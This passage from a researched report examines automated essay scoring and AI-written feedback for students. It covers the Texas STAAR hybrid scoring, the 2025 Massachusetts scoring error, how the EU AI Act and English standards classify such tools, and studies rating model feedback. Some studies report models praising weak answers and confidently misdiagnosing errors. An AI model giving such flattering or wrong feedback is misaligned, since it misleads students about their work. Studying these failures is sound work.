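Casabianca and colleagues propose measuring how well the engine predicts the true score, estimated from several human ratings, instead of how well it matches one fallible rater. Their statistic measures the proportion by which the engine reduces squared prediction error compared with giving every answer the average score. They mention one test question that would pass every usual check, with a QWK of 0.86 and almost no difference in averages, but the proportion was only 0.25.

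They also tested how much a poor scoring engine affects students' final results. Using data from 11,532 takers of an English test, they added random noise to the machine scores on one writing question until QWK fell from 0.90 to 0.57. On the full 32-question test, 96.8% of students still received the same performance level as under human scoring, compared with 90.0% on a 16-question version. A bad score on one question has more effect when there are fewer other questions to offset it.

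Other publications widen the range of evidence. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) covers human and automated scoring together. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues, 2026) applies the 2012 framework to a French certification exam, adds fairness measures, and tests whether scores that are likely to be wrong can be identified. For generative models, Casabianca and colleagues add evidence that scores stay stable over time.

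None of this shows that the engine bases its scores on the right features. RAND's *Contributions to Research on Automated Writing Scoring and Feedback Systems* warns that high agreement with human scores doesn't guarantee a meaningful assessment of, for example, how well a student uses evidence. The same warning applies to systems that base their feedback on such scores. An engine could match human scores by relying on features that merely accompany good writing, and advice based on those features would mislead students.

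### Hybrid scoring in Texas

Texas has used an automated engine since December 2023 to score written answers on its state tests, known as STAAR, though people still score some of them. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes the preparation, which starts with people. Educators choose sample answers that clearly illustrate each score. Human scorers practise on such samples and must pass a qualifying set before scoring students' work. The engine learns from human-scored answers to trial questions. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the agency gathered 3,000 answers for this purpose and had people score them in two rounds.

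The agency then tests the engine on answers it has not processed before, because an engine can do well on its training answers without learning to score new ones. According to *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the Texas Education Agency's technical report on that spring's reading and writing tests, Cambium Assessment, the company behind the engine, used 70% of the human-scored answers to build its models and 15% to combine them, and held back 15% for testing. Once human scores for the first students' answers came in, Cambium rebuilt the models on a sample of those answers and rescored every answer. This guards against differences between the trial answers and what students write in the real exam.

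To pass, the engine had to meet thresholds from the 2012 framework. Where a direct comparison was possible, its rate of exact agreement with human scorers also had to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the rate between two human scorers. In the company's own evaluation, all 24 questions passed on a random sample.

During live scoring, the engine scores every answer first, and software routes some of them to people for three reasons:

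| Reason for human scoring | Answers, spring 2024 | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Low confidence in the machine's score | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| Unusual vocabulary, language patterns or scores | 222,471 | 2.3% |

People scored about 2.7 million of the 9.7 million answers. The confidence figure comes from a separate model, trained on past cases to predict whether the engine's score will match the final human score. Answers in the lowest tenth by confidence go to a person. The share in the table is higher because the original and rebuilt engines each flagged about a tenth. The engine agreed less well with people on the flagged answers, which suggests that the routing picks out the right ones.

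The human scorer doesn't see the machine's score, and the human score becomes the official one. Because the two scores are independent, how often they agree is evidence of how well the engine scores. A second person reads a quarter of the short answers sent for human scoring and all of the essays. An expert settles any difference on a short answer and any difference of more than one point on an essay dimension. Staff review reports on routing and agreement every day, so they can notice faults while scoring is under way.

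The engine gives some answers zero without sending them to a person, including essays of eight words or fewer and essays that consist mostly of text copied from the test. These two categories made up 15% of grade 3 essays. Most of those zeros are probably right, but the random human check doesn't cover them.

A parent who doubts a score can also raise the concern with the school district, which can request a human rescore for a fee. The agency waives the fee if the score changes.

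Automation removed most of the human scoring, but the checks still require many people. The Texas Tribune reports that the agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024.

Lorié and Dadey add that a scoring engine in live use must give identical answers identical scores. They also say developers should test the whole chain of programs, track versions, and check for bias against language learners and students with disabilities. Developers of feedback tools could adopt all of these practices unchanged, except the requirement for identical output.

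### The 2025 error in Massachusetts

In the summer of 2025, an automated scoring engine gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays on the Massachusetts state tests (MCAS). Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) traces the discovery to a Lowell elementary school teacher, who noticed in mid-July that some pupils' scores didn't fit their essays and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, found two essays that seemed to be off by one and two points, and a third that had received zero out of seven, to which she gave a six.

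After being notified, the state education department had its testing contractor, Cognia, investigate and ensure that the affected essays were rescored. The department said that the score distributions of randomly selected batches were also reviewed again, and that the problem was resolved in early August, before full reports usually go to families in the fall. It publicly described the cause only as a temporary "technical issue". It also said that an average of one or two students per affected district were involved, which is hard to reconcile with 1,400 essays across 145 districts, or nearly ten per district.

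Massachusetts also has people score 10% of the essays to check the engine. If the department picks these essays at random, they should have included about 140 of the misscored ones. Yet the department said it learned of the fault during the period when districts can report discrepancies. Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking one essay in ten may not be enough for high-stakes results.

A larger sample might not have helped if staff looked only at overall agreement. Even if the faulty scores, which were 0.19% of the total, had each been six points off, the average squared difference between machine and human scores would have risen by only about 0.07. With a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the average squared difference expected by chance is about 5, so QWK would have dropped by just over 0.01. To find a rare fault, someone has to look at individual large gaps between scores, as the teacher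 in Lowell did.

The safeguards that worked in Massachusetts depended on having a recorded score. The state sent preliminary results to districts and gave them time to object. The teacher could compare a score with the essay and see that they didn't match, and a second reader could rescore the essay on the same seven-point scale. A central record also made it possible to correct scores in districts other than Lowell. The same safeguards catch errors unrelated to AI. The Texas Tribune reports that Texas experts rescored short typed answers, such as single words or numbers, during an annual review, and that nine campuses and five districts got better ratings as a result. The automated engine had graded none of those answers.

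A misleading comment would have been harder to notice than an obvious error like a zero on a good essay, because "develop your main idea further" could be sensible advice on almost any essay. The pupil might also have rewritten the essay before anyone objected, and correcting the comment wouldn't undo that work.

### Checks that do not carry over to comments

The thresholds for agreement and average differences have no direct equivalent for comments, since two different comments can be equally good. Experts can rate comments for quality, and one can calculate how well the experts agree, but the ratings go out of date quickly because they apply only to those comments and a new model will write different ones. A set of human-scored answers can test every future version of a scoring engine, because the right score for an answer stays the same.

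Routing answers to human reviewers carries over from scoring to feedback when the answers are blank, copied or off-topic, but less easily when the machine's confidence is low. The Texas confidence model is trained on whether the machine's scores matched a person's. A similar model for comments would first need experts to label many examples as sound or misleading, and the quality of those labels would limit its accuracy.

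An independent second reading is also much less useful for checking feedback than for checking exam scores. If a teacher wrote a comment without seeing the machine's and the two differed, an expert could not resolve the difference by choosing the correct one. When teachers review feedback before release, they read the machine's draft first, so their approval is weaker evidence than a matching score from someone who never saw the machine's score.

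Lorié and Dadey reach a similar conclusion about the written reports that accompany test scores. When a model writes new text for each student, that text is much harder to validate than text fixed in advance, because the programme would have to ensure that the model rarely, if ever, draws a conclusion the test's designers would reject. The 2014 *Standards* already call for the basis and limitations of automatically generated interpretations to be given. Lorié and Dadey expect state programmes to keep using interpretations that experts have validated in advance for the foreseeable future. They are concerned with high-stakes testing, where reports reach every family in a state, and a practice exercise hardly needs the same caution.

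Their solution would still restore some of the missing checks. If teachers wrote a dozen comments for the household question and the model only chose among them, experts could make the same choice independently. Agreement would again be measurable, though with an unweighted kappa, since the comments have no order. Teachers could also correct a faulty comment once for everyone. But a student who made a mistake nobody foresaw would get a comment meant for a different mistake.

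## What laws and official guidance require

Most of the checks on exam scores began as professional practice. The European Union is making similar checks compulsory for AI that evaluates students, although the European Commission currently interprets the law as excluding most formative feedback. England has no comparable statute and relies on product standards for developers, advice to teachers and the rules of its exam system.

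### Point 3(b) of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to risk. It bans a few uses and sets detailed requirements for those it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education. Whether a system counts as high-risk under the annex depends on its intended purpose as defined by its provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market.

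The list includes four educational uses: deciding on admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the consolidated text of July 2026, in which point 3(b) covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process".

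The purpose of formative feedback is to steer the learning process. A comment on the household answer assesses what the student understands about averages and proposes a next step. Read literally, point 3(b) might cover the comment even if no grade follows.

The European Commission interprets this more narrowly in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The draft defines evaluating learning outcomes as judging knowledge, skills or competences against relevant standards. The result can be a number or a qualitative judgement, so a comment without a mark can still meet the definition. But the draft classifies only summative evaluation as high-risk, which includes systems that determine final grades or intermediate grades that count toward a final result. Systems that give feedback and support during a course, such as adaptive learning systems,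 intelligent tutors and platforms that track students' progress, are outside the high-risk class.

The Commission also leaves out tools that students choose to use for learning outside formal education, unless their school requires them or they lead to a recognised credential.

Black and Wiliam define formative evaluation by how people use the evidence, whereas the Commission looks mainly at whether the evaluation leads to a grade or qualification. A practice comment that every student ignores is therefore formative in the legal sense. A system that writes helpful comments on graded coursework can still be high-risk if it also proposes the grade.

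### How well the draft fits the Act's wording

The purpose of the list supports the Commission's reading. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* explains that AI in education can determine the course of a person's education and career, and so affect their ability to earn a living. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 56*, a passage from the Act's preamble, mentions the evaluation of learning outcomes alongside lasting decisions such as admission and placement. The Commission's general page, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring as its example of a high-risk use in education. Formative feedback, such as a hint on a practice sheet, rarely has consequences that large.

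The clause about steering can also fit this reading. If a school uses an end-of-term test to decide which pupils take a remedial course, the clause would make clear that the evaluation is still high-risk, even though it directs further learning and the school awards no certificate. According to the draft, summative evaluation can itself steer a student's learning, which supports this interpretation.

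The wording of point 3(b) is harder to reconcile with a general exclusion for feedback, because it does not mention grades or final decisions, and a test can measure learning outcomes early in a course as well as at the end. The draft is also inconsistent. Paragraph 221 includes recommending remedial modules, adaptive resources and progression to harder material among the uses of an evaluation, but three paragraphs later the draft excludes systems that adjust the difficulty of course materials to a student's performance. A program that gives a pupil a short quiz and then assigns a remedial module seems to fit both descriptions.

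One way to reconcile the two paragraphs is to ask how much the steering changes a student's path. An easier next exercise changes little, but a term of remedial modules may leave a student unprepared for the advanced course. The draft sets no threshold between these cases. The Commission's position is therefore easier to defend for a comment on a single answer than for software that decides what a student will study for months.

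Guidelines can explain the list in Annex III but cannot shorten it. Article 7 of the Act lets the Commission remove a use from the list by formal amendment, but only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a final interpretation of the Act. If the court decided that point 3(b) covers formative systems, a provider could not rely on the guidelines to avoid the requirements.

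The Commission can also add uses in the listed areas. It must consider, among other criteria, whether people can opt out of the result, how easily it can be corrected, and whether those affected are vulnerable because of their age or lack of knowledge. On these criteria, a compulsory homework tool for ten-year-olds raises more concern than an optional mock-exam tool for university students, even if both only write comments.

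The guidelines still appear to be a draft. The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue them, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) gives 23 July as the deadline for comments. *Draft high-risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reports a target of the end of 2026 for the final version, which does not seem to have appeared by early December. A developer who designs a feedback tool around the current exclusion should allow for changes to it.

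### Borderline cases

The draft applies the distinction to a series of examples:

| System | High-risk under the draft? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grading and feedback for tests, quizzes and exams that count | Yes | It proposes grades that feed into the final evaluation |
| Learning assistant that reports on each student after every unit | Yes | The teacher also uses the reports to decide on grades |
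| Pronunciation tool | No | Students use the feedback to practise, and teachers do not use it for grades |
| Learning companion for neurodivergent students | No | Its output helps the teacher adapt lessons but does not determine grades |
| Calculator that averages existing grades | No, by exemption | It only performs a simple calculation |

The learning assistant is the most instructive case for developers. The Commission accepts that its ongoing guidance supports formative evaluation, but its unit reports contain grades, strengths and weaknesses, and the teacher draws on them at the end of the academic period. This link to grades makes the system high-risk. A teacher's access to the output is not the deciding factor, since the companion for neurodivergent students also gives information to a teacher.

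By this test, the Munich mock exam would fall outside point 3(b) because the students' results did not count. A tool like the one at Imperial College London would become high-risk if a department in the EU adopted it and the provider intended its optional marks to count toward the course grade, even if its comments to students stayed the same.

The Commission treats a comment writer and a grader as one system when they work together and their joint output influences a decision about a student, even if the provider sells them as separate modules.

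A school could take on a provider's legal obligations if it uses reports from a tool sold for ungraded practice to set final grades. Article 25 of the Act places those obligations on anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives a similar warning about modifying or rebranding a system that is already high-risk. A school that wants to keep its feedback tool out of the high-risk class therefore needs a rule for teachers as well as a suitable contract, because a teacher preparing end-of-year grades may be tempted to look at the tool's reports.

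### Why a human reviewer does not change the class

According to the Commission, a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a teacher approves everything it produces. Classification depends on the system's purpose, and a system that proposes exam grades has the same purpose whether or not a teacher confirms them. Human oversight is one of the Act's requirements for using a high-risk system lawfully, so adding a reviewer meets that requirement but does not remove the others.

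Human involvement can still matter for the exemptions in Article 6(3), which lawyers call the filter. A system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it meets one of four conditions, because it then does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. One case to test against these conditions is a tool that drafts a comment and a mark for a test that counts, and leaves the teacher to approve both.

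The first condition is that the system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by grade level. Scoring a piece of work involves a value judgement, so the tool does not meet this condition.

It also fails the condition for systems that improve the result of a finished human activity, because the teacher has not marked the test yet. Revising the model's judgement afterwards does not change this. A program that corrected the grammar of comments after the teacher had written them and decided on the marks might qualify.

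Another exemption covers tools that detect unusual patterns in decisions people have already made. In the Commission's example, software flags an instructor who usually gives high grades for an assignment but has suddenly given low ones for similar work, and a person investigates. A department could keep human markers and use such a tool to check their work.

The last exemption covers preparatory tasks, such as finding the relevant guidelines for an assessor. A draft mark goes beyond preparation because it evaluates a particular student's work, so the tool remains high-risk even if the teacher reads every answer in full.

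A provider who believes an exemption applies must document the reasons before selling the system and must register it. Osborne Clarke warns that the exemption may be narrower than many providers expect.

A system that profiles people cannot qualify for any of the four exemptions. In the Act, as in EU data protection law, profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance, interests or behaviour. The Commission expects many of the educational systems on the list to do this. A tool that combines a student's errors over a term to predict where they will struggle is probably profiling the student. The grade calculator also handles personal data, but it only averages existing marks and draws no conclusion about the person.

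However, profiling only removes the exemptions for systems already on the list. It does not make an unlisted system high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, an adaptive tutor can build a detailed profile of a student's weaknesses and remain outside point 3(b) as long as it only supports learning. If the Court of Justice adopted the literal reading, the same tutor would be high-risk and could not use an exemption. The meaning of the steering clause therefore matters most for feedback systems that profile students in detail.

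### What high-risk status demands

*The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education* (Limante, 2026), a slide presentation by a legal officer at the Commission's AI Office, lists the main requirements. The second column gives examples of what each could mean for software that grades essays.

| Requirement | Possible meaning for an essay grader |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Look for likely harms, such as low marks for unusual but valid arguments, and reduce them |
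| Data governance | Check that the essays used for training and testing represent the students who will take the test |
| Record keeping and logging | Keep records that let staff trace how a disputed score arose |
| Transparency | Tell the school what the system can and cannot do |
| Human oversight | Enable teachers to understand, override and stop the system |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Measure errors, handle blank or odd answers, and resist hidden instructions in essays |
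| Quality management | Follow written procedures for design, testing and updates |
| Conformity assessment | Show that the system meets the requirements before it goes on the market |

The provider has most of these obligations and must keep monitoring the system after the sale. Schools and universities that use it, which the Act calls deployers, must organise oversight, train staff and keep logs. They may also have to inform the people affected. Some deployers, including public bodies, must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights.

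Many of these duties resemble the practices of testing programmes in Texas and elsewhere. None of the duties requires evidence that students learn more. The omission is reasonable for a grading system, but it means extending the high-risk class to feedback tools would not by itself show whether their comments help.

The official text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

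Requiring awareness of automation bias is a modest demand, because a teacher who approves 200 draft marks in an hour may know all about the bias and still miss the errors. How well teachers resist it in practice has to be tested in experiments. Article 14 sets no minimum reading time and does not require reviewers to catch a set share of planted errors. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a school, the context includes how many drafts a teacher has to read and how much time is available, and the software company controls neither.

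Article 14 requires a second person's check only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It does not require a second reader for student work. The Texas programme goes further by using a second human reader for essays.

These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in mid-2026 through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, technical documents that set out how to meet the requirements. A system that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August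 2025, and by October 2026 only the standard on quality management had come out. Providers of grading systems therefore know which subjects they must cover but often lack an agreed way to show that they have done enough.

### EU duties that also apply to feedback

Some obligations apply to feedback tools even if they are not high-risk. Under Article 50, people must be told that they are interacting with AI unless this is obvious, and providers must mark generated content in a way that software can read. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that these duties began on 2 August 2026. Certain providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marking.

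The first duty clearly applies to a chatbot that discusses a student's proof. It applies less clearly when a teacher edits a model's draft and sends it under the teacher's own name, because the student is then dealing with the teacher. According to Limante's summary, the Act requires visible labels on deepfakes and on published texts about matters of public interest. Homework comments are neither, so the Act probably does not require the teacher to disclose how the comment was written, though a university may have its own rule.

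According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the amended Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires providers and deployers to support the AI literacy of employees who work with these systems, taking into account the employees' training and the people affected. For a feedback tool, a sensible course would include examples of comments that sound plausible but misdiagnose the problem in a student's work.

The Act also bans systems that infer students' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, a feedback tool may not use webcam images of a student's face to detect frustration and simplify its comments in response.

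None of these duties concerns whether a comment is correct. Under the draft guidelines, a provider in the EU can tell students that a model wrote their feedback, mark the text properly and train the staff without testing any of the model's diagnoses.

### England's product safety standards

England's standards cover the teaching itself in more detail. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) describes what products for schools and colleges should do to count as safe. The guidance is mainly for developers and suppliers, and schools can use it when choosing products. The department first published the standards in January 2025 and added sections on cognitive, emotional and social development a year later. Its presentation *Generative AI in Education* (2026) records that more than 1,000 pupils took part in discussions before the update.

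Under the standards, suppliers should state what a product is for and who should use it, and should support any claims with "robust and transparent evidence". A company that claims its product improves students' essays would need evidence about the essays, and a survey of satisfied teachers would hardly be enough. The standards do not specify a study design or a minimum effect, so schools have to judge the evidence themselves.

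Developers should also test each new version or model with a realistic and diverse range of users before release. This is important for feedback tools because suppliers often build on another company's model. The supplier is still responsible for ensuring that the whole product meets the standards. The required tests concern safety, but the department also expects products to perform consistently as intended. For a feedback tool, that could reasonably include checking whether the new model still diagnoses the same errors correctly.

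Unlike the Commission's draft, the English standards put automated marking and personalised feedback in one category, called assessment and analytics. They mainly distinguish products that learners use from those that only teachers use. The rules on evidence, testing and security cover both groups, while the rules on protecting pupils' thinking apply to products for learners.

By default, a product for learners should not give final answers or full solutions. It should start with hints or partial steps, ask the learner to try something or explain their thinking, and add detail gradually, showing a full solution only after the learner has made a genuine attempt. Exceptions are possible in specific cases, such as reviewing earlier material.

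These rules were evidently written for tutoring chatbots, and they work a little differently for comments on finished work. The student who wrote the household answer has already made an attempt, so a full explanation might be acceptable. But a tool that follows the recommended order would still start with a hint such as "Count the households that earn more than 30,000" and explain the effect of the large income later, which takes at least two exchanges. A system that sends one comment and never sees the student's reply can give only a hint, which may be too small, or an explanation, which may come too soon. The default also leaves limited room for the explicit corrections that Shute recommends for novices.

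Another section rules out flattery and unjustified confidence. The Munich tool's instruction to be consistently positive would conflict with this section if the model praised weak reasoning. Confident but wrong diagnoses are harder to prevent, because a developer can remove phrases such as "Brilliant idea!" with a better prompt but cannot make the model's comments tentative only when they are wrong.

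Under the standards, products for learners should record prompts and responses, which a school can use to check a sample of comments later. The standards also include a formal procedure for complaints about safety problems, but not about disputed advice. They do not require a teacher to approve each comment before a pupil sees it.

### Teachers' responsibility and AI as sole marker in England

A separate Department for Education policy paper on generative AI in education lets teachers use AI themselves for tasks including marking and feedback. They must check the output, and they and their school remain responsible for the final result. In January 2026 the education minister Olivia Bailey told Parliament that under this policy AI should enhance high-quality teaching and not replace it (Parallel Parliament, *Schools*, 2026).

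The rule works well when a teacher generates comments and then hands them out, because the teacher can check them first. When a product sends comments straight to pupils, the teacher may see them only afterwards or not at all. The school then has to rely on testing the product, limiting its use and reading a sample of the comments.

The rule for exam marking is firmer. The regulator Ofqual said in 2024 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work does not comply with its regulations, which require human judgement. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the largest exam boards in the UK, takes the same position on coursework that teachers mark. Teachers may use an AI tool but must review the whole piece of work and decide the mark themselves.

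The English rule is stricter than the practice in Texas, where software alone scores most written answers. It also goes beyond Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires effective oversight but does not require a person to read every answer. The rule protects each student from an unchecked machine score, but it eliminates most of the time savings that automation could bring. It applies only to marks, so a teacher in England can let a suitable product comment on a practice essay without reading the essay first, but must read the whole of a coursework essay before deciding its mark.

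## Studies in which experts rate the feedback

When a product sends comments straight to students, a school has to rely on someone having tested it. Researchers usually test a product by having experts rate a batch of its comments for accuracy, specificity, usefulness and tone. They can use old student work, so no student has to receive an untested comment. But these studies take time to publish, and many evaluate models that are now out of date.

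In a careful study, the researchers mix the model's comments with teachers' comments on the same work and hide who wrote which. Raters who know that a machine wrote a comment may judge it more harshly, or forgive faults they would not accept from a colleague. Length and phrasing can still reveal which comments came from the model. Several people should rate each comment independently, so that the researchers can measure how well the raters agree. Raters also need to see the student's work. The comment "You wrote that the median is higher, so look again at the largest income" is clear, specific and polite, but raters can tell that it is false only by reading the student's answer about household incomes.

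### 2,389 comments on a statistics exam

Herklotz and colleagues counted errors in the Munich comments. They did not compare the model with human tutors, because without the model, students on a course of about 300 would get no individual comments. The students took the mock exam in January 2024, and the study appeared in November 2025. The model worked from the lecturers' solutions. It was GPT-4-0613, so the results are for an older system.

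The researcher who grades the real exam read every comment and flagged anything that might mislead or confuse a first-semester student. A colleague then checked the flagged comments. They disagreed about eight and changed five. Any error that the first reader missed would not have been counted.

Reviewers found errors in 167 comments (7.0%). Of these, 137 were on incorrect answers, although almost half the answers were correct. About 11% of comments on incorrect answers therefore contained errors, compared with 2.6% of those on correct answers, so students who needed an explanation were about four times as likely to get a faulty comment as those who didn't.

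| What went wrong | Faulty comments |
|---|---|
| The model took quartiles from an earlier table, although the task had a new one | 34 |
| It treated a yes/no variable (children in the household) as the number of children | 30 |
| It showed one formula for the chi-squared statistic and explained another | 14 |
| It rejected "0.3021 euros" because the stored solution said "30 cents" | 10 |
| It confused ordered categories with unordered ones | 8 |
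| It left out which correlation coefficient suits ordered data | 6 |
| It invented content, such as birds and fish in a question about cats and dogs | Fewer than 5 |

Several of the common errors came from how the model handled the course materials, and lecturers could prevent some of them. For example, adding the accepted units to the stored solution would probably have fixed the problem with the cents.

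Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that students can easily notice from errors that sound convincing. Most students who typed 0.3021 euros will realise that they were right, though the comment may still frustrate them or unsettle those who were unsure. A student who reads a fluent but wrong explanation of a regression coefficient may believe it. The 7% includes both kinds of error, as well as mistranslated words, so the rate of errors that could do lasting harm is lower. In an end-of-course survey, 93% of respondents rated the comments as rather or very useful, but their ratings are weak evidence about errors they had no way to spot.

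The researchers also looked at whether students with equal scores got comparable advice. One task asked which of four options measure central tendency, and the correct choices were the mean, the median and the mode. Three students who missed only the mode received quite different comments. One comment reminded the student to check every option but explained no concepts. Another explained the difference between central tendency and dispersion. Only the third defined the mode, which is probably what all three students needed. This was a close reading of a single task, so it cannot show how often such differences occur. Herklotz and colleagues accept that comments may differ but argue that the differences should be deliberate.

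They also classified the content of all the comments on four tasks. Nearly all (97%) explained why the answer was right or wrong, but only 44% explained the underlying concept and 21% helped students check or manage their own learning. Praise or other remarks about the student appeared in 68%.

A newer model also made more errors where students had gone wrong. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 mark handwritten midterm exams in a computer graphics course in Saudi Arabia and checked the comments on 20 papers. The comments were accurate for 92.8% of the items on which students had lost marks and 97.8% of those with full marks. Drawings caused the most trouble. AlGhamdi teaches the course and was the only human grader, so the study cannot show whether another expert would have agreed. The two exams are also too different for a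 comparison of the models.

### Equal to teachers on average, but weaker at explaining errors

*Towards Adaptive Feedback with AI* (Seßler, Bewersdorff et al., 2025) compared feedback from a language model with feedback from people. The researchers selected 40 reports in which pupils in grades 6 to 8 at German schools had written up experiments on what yeast needs to produce carbon dioxide or what makes a pine cone close. The reports contained 109 errors. For each error, the researchers collected one comment from a practising or trainee teacher, one from a university expert in science education and one from GPT-3.5, which was cheap at the time and is now long outdated. Four raters with doctorates and teaching experience scored the shuffled comments from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

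| Criterion | Teachers | Experts | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the goal | 3.20 | 3.53 | 3.48 |
| Explains the error in context | 3.52 | 3.62 | 3.05 |
| Suggests what to do next | 3.84 | 3.78 | 3.99 |
| Has a constructive tone | 4.18 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
| Uses clear language | 3.91 | 3.67 | 4.01 |
| Uses suitable technical terms | 4.17 | 3.96 | 4.00 |
| **Average** | 3.81 | 3.83 | 3.78 |

The average ratings are almost the same, but the model scored significantly lower on explaining the error, and only on that criterion. It matters more than most in formative feedback, because a friendly tone or correct terminology can't make up for a poor diagnosis.

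One pupil hypothesized that a pine cone closes when it is cold and dark. This combines two variables, so the experiment could not show which of them closes the cone. GPT-3.5's feedback was to test one variable at a time, with separate experiments for cold and darkness. The raters gave this feedback the top score for next steps but the lowest score for explaining the error, because it included no explanation of what was wrong with the hypothesis. A pupil could follow the advice and still make the same mistake in the next experiment.

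The task was also easier than giving feedback in a classroom, because Seßler and colleagues told the model, the teachers and the experts which error each report contained. The study therefore measures how well the model explains a known error, but a classroom tool also has to find the error.

The model and the teachers struggled with different errors. Across the 109 errors, ratings of the model's explanations correlated with ratings of the teachers' at only 0.06, compared with 0.41 between teachers and experts. This supports having teachers review the model's drafts, since a teacher will often do well where the model does badly. But the teacher needs to think about the error first, because a draft that goes straight to sensible next steps can easily look complete.

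### Where the work needs interpretation

A model can apply a rule such as a minimum word count more easily than judge whether a reflection is thoughtful. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Feedback for Formative Assessment in Higher Education*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4-0613 on 25 submissions from a web programming course at Griffith University in Australia, plus two invented ones. The students had reviewed one another's code and then written a reflection on the reviews they received. GPT-4 and the human markers used the same rubric.

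GPT-4 and the human markers agreed completely on ten submissions that earned full marks and on five in which students had not attempted a required part. They disagreed when quality was the issue. The markers took half a mark off each of five peer reviews, mostly for being too brief. GPT-4 gave three of these full marks and took only a quarter of a mark off the other two. In a reflection, one student answered "Yes" when asked what the week's exercise had taught them. The marker deducted a quarter of a mark, but GPT-4 deducted nothing, noting that the text exceeded the 40-word minimum, "indicating thoughtful introspection". Li and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. The study treats the human markers as the standard, although a second marker might sometimes have agreed with GPT-4.

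Pyle, Ross and Nassehi (2026), in *AI-Generated Formative Feedback for Engineering Lab Reports*, noticed a similar divide in an informal comparison at the University of Bristol. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, usually agreed with people on narrow criteria, such as whether the abstract gives the report's aim. It was less reliable on whether a student had correctly identified the sources of error, which requires knowledge of the experiment.

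*Beyond Score Accuracy* compares the comments that instructors and three models from 2025 (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) gave on 3,041 answers to computer science questions at a Spanish university. For answers that earned 0 to 2 points out of 10, instructors pointed out a misconception in 31.5% of their comments and the models in only 5 to 7%. The models praised about half of these answers, while the instructors praised less than a quarter. The models also suggested improvements in 60 to 77% of these comments, compared with 3.3% for the instructors. As with GPT-3.5 and the pine cone, the models gave advice more readily than they identified what the student had misunderstood. However, no expert read all these comments. The researchers used a program that searched for words such as "incorrect", so it could miss misconceptions that the models addressed more gently, which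 could explain part of the gap.

A comment can also be accurate but focus on a minor problem. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026) compared six older models, including Google's Gemini 2 Flash, with teachers of university writing courses. One student had filled a paragraph with things they and their twin both love. The teacher asked how all the details worked together to develop one central idea, and who the essay was for. Gemini pointed out that several sentences in a row began with "I love". Raters who check each comment only for accuracy and tone could approve both, even though the teacher's comment addresses the bigger problem. None of the models matched how teachers changed their focus between drafts and between stronger and weaker students.

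### A rubric for hints

The August 2026 study *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* provides a rubric for comments that should help a student try again without giving away the answer. The setting was an introductory Python course at a large American university, in which students explain in plain English what a few lines of code do. Nine teaching assistants each commented on 30 answers, and OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, commented on all 90. Each of the 360 comments could earn up to two points on five criteria:

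| Criterion | Two points | No points |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Names something important that the student got right | Praises something wrong or ignores what is right |
| Identification | Clearly states a critical error or omission | Misses the main problem or calls something correct wrong |
| Guidance | Gives specific advice that is likely to improve the answer | Gives no advice, or misleading advice |
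| Concealment | Reveals nothing beyond what the student already understands | Gives away the answer or the exact missing piece |
| Conversational language | Speaks to the student briefly and naturally | Is confusing, far too long or off topic |

Three of the researchers rated the comments without knowing who had written them, and the study used the median of their ratings. They had first practised on three rounds of 20 comments and discussed their disagreements. Even so, QWK between each pair of raters was only 0.55 to 0.58 for the total score, well below the 0.70 that testing programmes expect of a scoring engine. Nearly every comment got full marks on conversational language, so two of the three pairs had a QWK below 0.27 there, even though they gave identical scores more than 90% of the time.

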